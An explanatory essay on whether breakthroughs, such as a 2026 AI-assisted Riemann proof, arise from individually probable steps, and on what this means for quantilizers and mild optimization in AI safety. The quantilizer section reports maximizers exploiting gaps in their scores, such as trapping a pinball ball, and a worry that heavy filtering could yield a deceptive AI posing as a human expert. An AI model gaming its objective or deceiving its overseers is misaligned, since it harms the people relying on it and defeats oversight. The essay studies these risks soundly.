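# Whether scientific breakthroughs decompose into individually unsurprising steps

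## The question and the terms it needs

Many discoveries look very improbable as finished results, but each step towards them may have been ordinary for someone who had got that far. How often this is true is a question for historians and psychologists of science, and it can be stated precisely using probability theory. The answer matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because some designs for safe systems keep them close to ordinary human behaviour, and it is unclear whether such a system could discover anything important.

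The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a recent example. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing those places helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

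Hardly anyone had expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Only days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, as Häggström (2026) noted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous open questions. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that any further problem on the list would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In an exchange that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

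Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives a different impression. He had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. The argument there needed a chain of theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge expects this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and adds, "And yet, what else could it be?"

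Both reactions may be right. The question is whether a discovery that looks very improbable as a whole came through steps that were each fairly probable for someone in the discoverer's position at the time.

It is not yet clear whether even the Riemann proof decomposes into individually unsurprising steps. In March 2026 Tao said that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician, however, and the proof may still have needed a new connection. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until people understand why the argument works, they can hardly judge which of its steps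 were natural.

### Measuring how improbable something is

A *breakthrough* here means a major result that informed people would have rated very unlikely shortly before work on it began. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind his proof starts on October 6, 2026. The Metaculus forecast from July, which Mowshowitz reports was in the 2040s, therefore fits this definition better than the mid-November forecast of 2035.

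A *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which some trusted source, such as a competent human or an untuned AI model, would produce each possible action or output. For example, a careful chemist choosing her next experiment might have a base distribution of 60% for a standard test, 39% for a variation on it, and 1% for something eccentric.

A *step* is one choice in a sequence, judged by its probability given everything that came before it. If a mathematician who has just reduced a problem to bounding a certain sum might use a particular inequality 3 times in 10, the probability of that step is 3 in 10. It doesn't matter that the same person would have given that line of algebra a probability of practically zero on the first day of the project, when the sum did not yet exist.

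The size of a step depends on how finely the work is divided. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, one guide to the Riemann proof, divides the argument into 14 components, while the Lean archive behind the proof has 175,187 modules. A whole component might be surprising to think of even if every module inside it is routine. If the steps are small enough, the claim that breakthroughs consist of probable steps becomes trivially true. Any proof is a string of characters, and random typing on a fifty-key keyboard has a 1 in 50 chance of producing the right character each time. The claim is only interesting for steps that a working scientist would recognise as decisions.

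*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. The superforecasters' 10% corresponds to 3.3 bits and Claude's 0.05% to about 11 bits. The surprisals of successive steps add up, so two steps of 10% each come to 6.6 bits, which is the surprisal of a 1% event.

Two terms compare an optimizer, meaning any system that selects options for their value, with the base distribution it started from. The *density ratio* of an option is how many times more likely the optimizer makes it than the base distribution did. If the chemist picks the eccentric experiment once in 100 times and the optimizer picks it once in 20, the density ratio is 5. The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the options the optimizer chooses. Suppose the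 base distribution is uniform over four options and the optimizer chooses evenly between two of them. Each of those two has a density ratio of 2, so the KL divergence is 1 bit.

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the density ratio of one option is large. For example, an optimizer might follow the base distribution almost all the time but give a 1% chance to one option that the base distribution would produce once in a million tries. The density ratio of that option is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits because the optimizer takes the option so rarely. If the option is a catastrophe, the density ratio is the more important number.

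### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A *mild optimizer* improves on a base distribution by a limited amount and does not seek the best possible option. The best-known design is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of her work, illustrates the motive with an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If the system is built to make as much as possible, it will not try to avoid causing a crash, because its goal does not mention crashes.

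A quantilizer ranks the options in its base distribution by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what the trusted source might have done. At q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer limited to what the source might do.

Quantilization is attractive because it offers a guarantee about harms that the value estimate leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a full proof, and the argument is short when costs are never negative. D(a) is the base probability of an option a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of a, and C(a) is the hidden cost of a.

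The options that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q. Their new probabilities must sum to 1, so the quantilizer multiplies each of them by 1/q. The discarded options get zero. An option that straddles the cut gets whatever probability remains, which never exceeds 1/q times its base probability. For every option, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Since C(a) is zero or more, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality:

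Q(a) × C(a) ≤ D(a) × C(a)/q.

Adding this up over all the options gives the expected cost under the quantilizer on the left and the expected cost under the base distribution, divided by q, on the right:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

So a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as the source it draws on, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are. Suppose one in a thousand of a human planner's plans would do a million dollars of damage that the value estimate misses. The planner's expected damage is $1,000 per plan. In the worst case for the quantilizer, the damaging plan ranks at the very top, which gives these figures:

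| q | Largest possible density ratio | KL divergence, in bits | Chance of the damaging plan, at most | Expected damage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs never being negative. If half of the planner's options carry a hidden benefit worth 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the average hidden cost is zero. With q = 0.5, the bound is twice that average, which is also zero, yet the quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey shows how the guarantee weakens when hidden benefits are possible. If they can be as large as c, the bound on hidden losses loosens by c(1 − q)/q, which is nine times c for q = 0.1. If hidden benefits and harms have no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only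 straightforward imitation of the source keeps one.

Where the guarantee holds, quantilizing obtains the most estimated value of any strategy with the same ceiling on the density ratio. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, the harm it could do has no upper limit, since all the harm might come from that action. A quantilizer's protection therefore depends on never taking such an action, and this restriction matters for discovery.

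Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score left out part of what the designer wanted. In a pinball video game, for instance, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to keep it there indefinitely. In all three tasks, a system that maximized the score exploited the omission and did badly by the designer's real standard. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of human play, did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Some of that shortfall may come from the training, since the quantilizers were approximations that had learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts.

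### The worry, and a possible way out

A modest improvement on human play is useful, but it is far from a breakthrough. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a system that draws a single output from an AI model that has learned to produce what a good human would do. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve the open problems of quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the model's base distribution.

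The safety guarantee rests on an inequality that applies to cures and disasters alike. If the base distribution gives an outcome probability p, the quantilizer gives it probability at most p/q. Suppose a brilliant solution has a base probability of one in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer then finds it at most once in ten million tries on average. To make the solution likely, q has to fall to about one in a billion. The guarantee then allows expected harm up to about a billion times that of the base distribution, so it offers little protection.

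The ranking by estimated value may separate the two outcomes, placing the solution near the top and the disaster near the bottom, which would help. But the quantilizer is meant for cases in which nobody can trust the ranking that far, and even a perfect ranking does not raise the upper limit on the solution's probability.

The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many outputs from the model and return the best one. As more draws tighten this filter, Jermyn writes, the output may resemble the work of an extremely capable biologist on her best day, but it may also come from the model imitating something other than a good human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The computation required grows as 1/q, while the gain in bits grows only as the logarithm of 1/q. A commenter objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than outright optimizers on tasks that need little filtering.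 That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't cover tasks that need a lot of filtering.

Applying the caution to each step might avoid this problem. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a complete solution drawn in a single attempt. A system could instead choose one move at a time, staying close to what a competent person would do at that point and looking at the result before choosing again. If breakthroughs consist of unsurprising steps, a system that is conservative at every step could still reach one. It might not remain safe, however, because small departures from the base distribution may accumulate over a long sequence, and a series of ordinary-looking steps might also lead to a disaster.

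A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested a related idea, which was to ask the model only for the research of a pretty good biologist and train it on its own outputs, so that the standard for "pretty good" would gradually rise. Jermyn agreed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive machine, but was not very reassured, because a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model seemed entirely plausible.

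How improbable an outcome is depends on who assigns the probability, what they know, and when. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after Alpöge's announcement, the prediction-market price for a resolution of P versus NP, another famous open problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The surprisal of a resolution fell from 4.3 bits to less than 1, although nobody had made progress on the problem itself. Mowshowitz thinks the new price is an overreaction and the old one was too low. Claude's probability of 0.05% had a similar flaw. According to its own later review, its main mistake was overlooking that a question about a proof was evidence that one might already exist.

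Forecasts of this kind also differ from a base distribution because they estimate the chance that anyone, by any means, will solve a problem before a certain date. A base distribution gives the chance that one particular source will produce the solution when asked, and only this chance enters the quantilizer's guarantee. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer built on the habits of chemists in 1900 would satisfy the same inequality as one built on those of chemists today, but it would almost never propose some experiments that any modern student could suggest.

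## How a chain of probable steps reaches an improbable result

The probability of a whole sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its steps, as long as each step's probability takes account of everything before it. For three steps a, b and c,

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b).

The chain rule of probability follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(b given a) is the share of cases with a that also have b, so multiplying it by P(a) gives the share of all cases that have both. The same reasoning extends to c and any number of later steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why surprisals add. KL divergences also add over steps, which matters for a mild optimizer that makes one choice at a time.

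The chain rule of probability factors every distribution over sequences, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can therefore be broken down into conditional steps, and so can a winning lottery ticket, whose digits are drawn one after another. The existence of such a breakdown is no evidence that a discovery was easy to make.

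### Every long history is improbable

A tiny probability for a whole chain of steps is not evidence that the chain was difficult to produce. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and writes down the results, that exact record had a probability of about one in 10^30, even though each result had a probability of 50%. Anyone can produce another record just as improbable in ten minutes. A researcher's notebook for the past year is improbable in the same way, whether or not she discovered anything.

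The relevant quantity is the probability of reaching any outcome that would count as a success. Suppose success means at least 60 heads in 100 tosses. Each sequence of tosses is as improbable as any other, but about 3.6 × 10^28 of them qualify, and their combined probability is 2.8%. If success requires 100 heads, only one sequence qualifies, and the probability is about one in 10^30.

A theorem usually has several proofs, and each can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Suppose a mathematician is certain to find a particular proof that takes 1,000 sentences, each of which she could word in ten equally likely ways. Her exact text then has a probability of one in 10^1000, or a surprisal of about 3,300 bits, all of which comes from the wording. Any estimate of how surprising the proof was must therefore count equivalent texts as one. It must also define success without using the result.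 A laboratory's success will look extremely improbable if only the exact compound it found counts, and almost certain if anything publishable does.

How surprising a step looks also depends on how finely it is divided, since a one-in-a-million idea can be described as a single step or as 20 successive yes-or-no choices. It also depends on how the options are grouped. A chemist might have a 30% chance of deciding to heat a mixture, but only a 0.1% chance of deciding to heat it to exactly 83 degrees. If any temperature between 70 and 95 degrees would have worked, specifying the exact temperature makes her choice look far more surprising than it was.

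One way to make the choice of step size less arbitrary is to divide the work at the points where the searcher learns whether she is on the right path. If she makes twenty yes-or-no guesses and gets no feedback until the end, her chance of getting them all right is about one in a million. If she learns the answer after each guess, she needs at most two tries per question, or 40 in all.

### Feedback and retention

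*Intermediate feedback* is an early signal that a partial result is on the right path. *Retention* means keeping a good partial result so that the next attempt starts from it. Together they can make it possible to reach an improbable result in few attempts.

Suppose a discovery needs T steps, and a researcher gets each one right with probability p. If she learns only at the end whether the whole chain was right, and must start over if it wasn't, each attempt succeeds with probability p^T, so she needs 1/p^T attempts on average. If she learns after every step whether it was right, and keeps it if it was, each step takes 1/p tries on average and the whole chain takes T/p. With p = 0.1 and T = 10, she needs on average ten billion attempts at the whole chain if she learns only at the end, and 100 tries at single steps if she learns after each one. The finished chain has a surprisal of 33 bits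 in both cases.

She needs both feedback and retention. Suppose she notices every mistake immediately but has to go back to the beginning each time. She no longer finishes doomed attempts, but she still needs about 11 billion tries at single steps. If instead she keeps all her work but gets no feedback, she can't tell which part to change, so she is again searching through ten billion combinations.

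Even a few checks make a large difference. The following table divides the same one-in-ten-billion chain into equal stretches, with a reliable check at the end of each.

| Number of checks | Chance of getting one stretch right | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the end) | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

The stretches need not be equally hard. If nine steps each have a probability of 1 in 10 and one has a probability of 1 in a million, the discovery takes 1,000,090 tries on average, and all but 90 of them go on the single hard step. With good feedback, then, the number of tries depends mostly on the largest surprisal between one check and the next, and little on the total surprisal of the discovery. We can therefore make the question about breakthroughs definite by asking whether the discoverer ever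 had to get through a very improbable stretch without any sign of being on the right path.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, used a safe to illustrate the value of feedback. Its lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying the 100^10 combinations blindly would go through half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each, and open the safe after about 500. The dials stay where he leaves them in both cases, so the clicks account for the whole difference.

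The clicks help because the right setting of each dial doesn't depend on the others. When changes work only in combination, there may be no sign of progress until all of them are in place.

Simon compares the click to a partial result that a problem solver recognises as progress. He adds that experience with similar problems also guides the solver. In the terms used here, experience raises p, while feedback adds a check. He claims that all human problem solving, including the most insightful, combines trial and error with this kind of selectivity. The safe example can't establish so broad a claim, because it assumes a lock that clicks, and whether hard scientific problems provide clicks is the point in dispute.

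### The two watchmakers

Simon's other example, about two watchmakers called Hora and Tempus, isolates the effect of retention, because both men always know which part comes next and neither has to search. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. When Hora is interrupted, he loses at most the unit he is working on.

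If the phone has a one in 100 chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus completes only about four of every 100,000 watches he begins. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

That figure is wrong. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a reading guide for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch spotted the mistake, and gives a corrected calculation. Adding one part without interruption takes t = 1/0.99 tries on average. Before each of those tries the watchmaker must have assembled all the earlier parts, and an interruption forces him to assemble them again. If S(k) is the average number of steps needed to assemble k parts, then

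S(k) = t + t × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0,

which adds up to t + t² + … + t^k. For Tempus, with 1,000 parts in one piece, this comes to 2,316,257 steps. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten, which takes him 1,174 steps. He is therefore 1,973 times as fast. The same formula with t = 10 and k = 10 gives the 11 billion tries of the researcher who must return to the beginning after each mistake.

Simon mistakenly compared the work each man loses per interruption, 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. This leaves out the nine in ten attempts at a unit that Hora completes, each of which takes ten steps. An average attempt takes Tempus about 100 steps and Hora between nine and ten, so the ratio is about half what Simon used. Saltzer credits Simon with knowing roughly what the answer should be. The error doesn't affect the argument, since interruptions add only about 6% to Hora's work and multiply Tempus's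 by more than 2,000.

Simon used the watchmaker parable to answer H. Jacobson's earlier estimate of how long evolution should take. Jacobson had assumed that the expected time to reach a complex form is inversely proportional to its probability, which gave times so long that evolution itself looked improbable. Simon's calculation includes stable intermediate forms and gives much shorter times. He warned against taking his own numbers seriously. He thought the watchmaker parable understates the benefit of intermediate forms, and that the safe example may overstate it because it treats all arrangements of the parts as equally likely.

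Hora also needed a watch that divides into stable units, and the parable doesn't explain how he came up with one. Saltzer notes that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. In research, choosing how to divide a problem may be the most surprising step, and the other steps may become routine only after that choice is made.

### When the feedback is unreliable

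Few scientific signals are as clear as a click. An experiment can succeed by accident, and a promising lemma can lead nowhere. Suppose a check accepts every right step but also accepts wrong steps at a rate f. Out of many tries, a share p are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass anyway. The probability that an accepted step is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.01, an accepted step is right 92% of the time, but a chain of ten accepted steps is entirely right only 42% of the time. With f = 0.1, an accepted step is right 53% of the time and the whole chain about 0.2% of the time. The table below also gives the average number of tries needed to finish a chain, and the average number needed to finish a correct one if a reliable test at the end sends the researcher back to the start after each failure.

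| Rate at which wrong steps pass (f) | Accepted step is right | Whole chain is right | Tries to finish a chain | Tries to finish a correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 42% | 92 | 217 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.2% | 53 | about 32,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

A careless check makes a researcher look more productive because she finishes chains sooner. At f = 0.1, she finishes a chain in about half the time she would need with a perfect check, but the chain is almost always wrong. Only the final test can show that it is wrong, and in some fields that test comes decades later or never.

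Longer chains need better checks. With p = 0.1, for a chain to be right half the time, the check can pass at most about one wrong step in 125 if the chain has ten steps, and about one in 1,300 if it has 100. Rejecting a right step is much less harmful if the researcher will probably come back to it. If no wrong steps get through, rejecting a right one only delays her.

Lean brings f close to zero for invalid deductions, but it doesn't test whether a valid lemma is useful for proving the theorem. A mathematician can prove hundreds of lemmas in Lean and be no nearer to the theorem, and she may still have little more than a hunch about which ones are useful.

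### Selection that changes the odds

The calculations above keep the odds of each step fixed, but in practice success at one step can change what is likely at the next. This happened in the maize-breeding experiment that C. G. Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896. He and his successors measured the oil in individual ears and bred each new generation from the oiliest. For most of the experiment they kept about one ear in five, and more recently 12 out of 60 (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*). They also bred one line for low oil, and others for high and low protein.

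The original variety, Burr's White, had 47 grams of oil per kilogram of kernel. After 100 generations, the high-oil line had 224. By generation 61, the selected lines already had average values beyond those of any unselected strain of maize, and the gap in oil between the high and low lines was 34 times the typical spread between ears in the original population.

No single generation accounts for this. The high-oil line gained 2.2 grams per kilogram per generation, about half the original spread, over the first nine generations, and 1.6 grams per generation from generation 59 to generation 100. In the early years, the offspring retained only about half the advantage of the ears the breeders had chosen.

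A single round of selection could not have produced the same result, however strict it was. If the oil content of Burr's White followed a bell curve, the best of a million ears would have had less than 70 grams per kilogram. The breeders reached 224 grams per kilogram by measuring 60 ears a generation, or about 6,000 over the century. Choosing the best fifth is roughly what a quantilizer with q = 0.2 does, but the breeders did this 100 times, on a population that had shifted a little each time.

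The result would have been extremely improbable at the outset. An analysis at generation 76 estimated that 54 genetic factors separated the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that about a quarter of the copies in Burr's White were the favourable version. If the copies combined independently, a plant with two favourable copies of every factor would have occurred about once in 10^65 plants. Selection made the favourable versions more common, so combinations that were practically impossible in 1896 became ordinary. No single step was large. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* puts the number of contributing regions of the genome at 50 or more, each responsible for no more than 2% of the difference in oil.

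Geneticists disagree about where all the variation came from. The breeders brought in no outside seed, according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*. Walsh argued that new mutations must have contributed. Dudley thinks that the large number of factors in the original maize can explain the long response, and that epistasis, in which one gene's effect depends on others, was probably important too. A gene that makes no difference in Burr's White may matter a great deal once selection has changed other genes. If so, some of the later steps would have had no effect on oil in 1896, because they became useful only after earlier steps.

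The experiment also shows that this process can reach a limit and can change other traits along the way. The low-oil line made no progress after generation 76, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* gives its final oil content as almost zero, so it could hardly fall further. In the high-oil line, starch fell from 435 to 336 grams per kilogram between generations 65 and 100, although nobody was selecting for less starch.

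Maize is a favourable case for discovery by small steps because the breeders could measure every ear, and a slightly oilier ear was slightly better. A mathematician who has found a tenth of a proof may have no comparable sign of progress.

### Steps that are certain but hard to find

A step can have a high conditional probability and still be practically impossible to find. Consider the sentence "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97". Someone who starts with 83 and 97 can multiply them and write the sentence in seconds, but someone who has to write it from left to right must factor 8051 after writing "are". The number determines its factors, so the rest of the sentence has a conditional probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero. Factoring a four-digit number is only tedious, but cryptographers usually assume that ordinary computers have no efficient way to factor numbers hundreds of digits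 long.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses this example to show a limit on language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A program can quickly reproduce the exact distribution of these sentences by picking two random primes, multiplying them and printing the sentence. If factoring is hard, no efficient model that writes from left to right can do the same, and once the numbers are long enough, such a model's output has almost no overlap with the correct sentences. This is because anyone with a model that could finish these sentences correctly could factor a large number by giving the model the beginning of a sentence containing that number.

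Arnon and colleagues extend the result to every one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Writing the input and then the output is easy, but writing them in the opposite order is hard. A system that can insert text anywhere avoids the problem with prime factors by writing the factors first and then inserting their product in front of them. But if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, an ordinary program can efficiently produce some distributions that such a system can't without private memory.

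Private memory can help a great deal. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A system that stores the seed can easily write the string piece by piece. A system that has access only to its previous output seems to need to search through all 2^k possible seeds, where k is the length of the seed in bits. Arnon and colleagues prove that a system without private memory can imitate one with k bits of it, but the computation required grows roughly in proportion to 2^k. 2^k is about a million for 20 bits, and for 128 bits a computation of that size is far beyond any computer.

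These theorems concern cryptographic problems, and most scientific problems may be nothing like them. But they show why the order of a published argument can mislead. A proof may begin with a strange constant that looks like inspired guesswork to a reader, although its author worked it out last, using routine algebra in notes that nobody else has seen.

They also show why a step's probability must be relative to someone with limited time and computing power. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would give every provable theorem a probability of 1 before anyone began work, and no proof would surprise it.

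Even when every next-step probability is easy to compute, planning a whole sequence may not be. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) deals with models of this kind, for which finding the most probable complete sequence, or restricting the model exactly to sequences with some desired property, can still be hard. A searcher would most like to know how probable each next step is given that the search eventually succeeds. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to

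P(step) × P(eventual success given the step).

If success is possible at all, these probabilities exist, and someone who could choose steps according to them would reach a solution without a failed attempt. But in most research nobody can calculate the second factor, the chance of eventual success from each new position, and a promising partial result is at best a rough indication of it.

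## Estimating how probable a discovery was before it was made

Researchers estimate a discovery's probability indirectly, because nobody can rerun history to see how often it happens. Some count how often separate people make the same discovery at about the same time, and their counts suggest that many famous discoveries were fairly likely by the time they happened. Others use language models or citation records to score how unexpected a paper is. Celebrated papers tend to score above average, which seems to conflict with the first result.

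### Discoveries that happen more than once

A *multiple discovery*, or multiple, is one that two or more people or teams make independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, gives the example of the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray filed his own claim.

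In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that every discovery is in principle a multiple and that those with a single discoverer need a special explanation. Some of these later turn out to repeat forgotten work. In other cases, a second scientist was close behind and gave up after hearing the news. Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Even great scientists often duplicated others' discoveries. In about 400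 of Lord Kelvin's papers, Merton found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned someone else had also made.

### From multiples to probabilities

When two or more teams independently make the same discovery, that is evidence that it was probable for people in the right position. Suppose five teams are all one step away from a discovery. If each has a 20% chance of taking that step, there is a 26% chance that at least two will. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least two will is only about 1 in 100,000. For a discovery chosen in advance, learning that at least two teams had made it would therefore favour the 20% hypothesis over the 0.1% hypothesis by about 26,000 to one.

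The Poisson distribution extends this reasoning to a whole list. It applies when many people might make a discovery, each has a small chance, and no one's success affects anyone else's. If μ is the average number of people who succeed in a given period, the probability that exactly k of them succeed is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery in that period, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that more than one does. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price pictured 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, and compared the result with Merton's counts.

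| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries, if μ = 1 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The Poisson model makes it possible to estimate μ without knowing how many discoveries had one discoverer or none. For example, the expected ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply a μ of about 0.85. Fitting all his multiples gives a higher estimate, about 1.4, because a few had six or more discoverers.

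The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same distribution to 579 multiples in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), and used it to argue that discoveries are not inevitable. If only 1% of possible discoveries went unmade in a period, μ would have to be 4.6, and there would be about three triplets for every two doublets. In Merton's list, doublets outnumber triplets by 3.5 to one. On this model, a discovery that has become possible is quite likely to be made in a given period, but many such discoveries are made only later.

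Publication complicates Simonton's argument because most people stop looking for a result once it is in print. A discovery that ten teams would eventually have made may therefore be recorded with only one or two discoverers. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that the speed of communication explains the counts better than pure chance does. If they are right, μ may be higher than the lists suggest.

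μ is also easy to overinterpret because it depends on both the number of people trying and each person's chance of success. Five people with a 20% chance each give a μ of 1, and so do 1,000 people with a 0.1% chance each. About 26% of discoveries would be multiples in either case, but an individual's success has a surprisal of 2.3 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second. Simonton thought the second case, with many attempts and a small chance for each, was closer to the truth. A high μ for the scientific community therefore doesn't mean that a quantilizer built on one scientist's habits would make the discovery.

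An average over many discoveries can also hide the hardest ones. If half of all possible discoveries had a μ of 2 and the other half were practically out of reach, 30% of the total would still be multiples. Merton's list has far more cases with six or more discoverers than a single value of μ can explain, so μ probably varied a great deal. Some breakthroughs may have been among the discoveries that were nearly out of reach.

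### Problems with the lists

The compilers of these lists often counted loosely similar inventions as the same discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* mentions the light bulb, which people credit to Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia, though the three men built different lamps. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a general class of inventions with the individual inventions in it. "Some kind of electric lamp" was far more probable than Edison's lamp, just as "heat the mixture" is more probable than "heat it to 83 degrees".

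Some multiples match much more exactly. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now known as the Bernoulli numbers, and their books appeared posthumously in 1712 and 1713. Japan had very little scientific contact with Europe at the time. Both men wanted a general formula for sums of powers, such as 1³ + 2³ + … + n³, and anyone who works out that formula will encounter these numbers. The problem itself seems to have made the result likely, more than any shared scientific culture did.

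Discoveries counted as multiples can also be years apart. Only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, and about a third spanned ten years or more. Two discoveries a decade apart are weak evidence that the result was likely in either year.

The independence of two discoveries is harder to check than their dates. It doesn't matter if both discoverers read the same earlier papers, because the aim is to estimate how probable the next step was for someone who had read them. But a hint of the other's result matters a great deal, because a researcher who hears even a rumour that a rival has succeeded learns that the problem is solvable, and perhaps which approach to try.

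The lists also omit how many discoveries the compilers looked through to find the multiples. If a million possible discoveries each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being made twice, about ten would be, and someone who collected those ten might conclude that duplication was normal. Merton's study of Kelvin does give a rate, about 8 duplicated discoveries for every 100 papers, although it can include only the ones that Kelvin found out about and mentioned.

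Newer studies find multiples more systematically. In *Idea Twins* (2020), Michaël Bikard used an algorithm to look for papers that were published around the same time and that later authors repeatedly cite side by side as joint sources of one idea. Specialists in the field thus judge whether the ideas are the same. But the algorithm finds only the twins that later scientists noticed and considered worth citing, so it still can't give the overall rate of multiples.

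Structural biology comes closer to having a full count of discoveries, including those made more than once. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which usually keeps each structure confidential until its paper appears. In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this database to identify teams that had finished the same structure before either result was public. Teams that were beaten to publication were only 2.5% less likely to publish, so most of the duplicates still appear in print.

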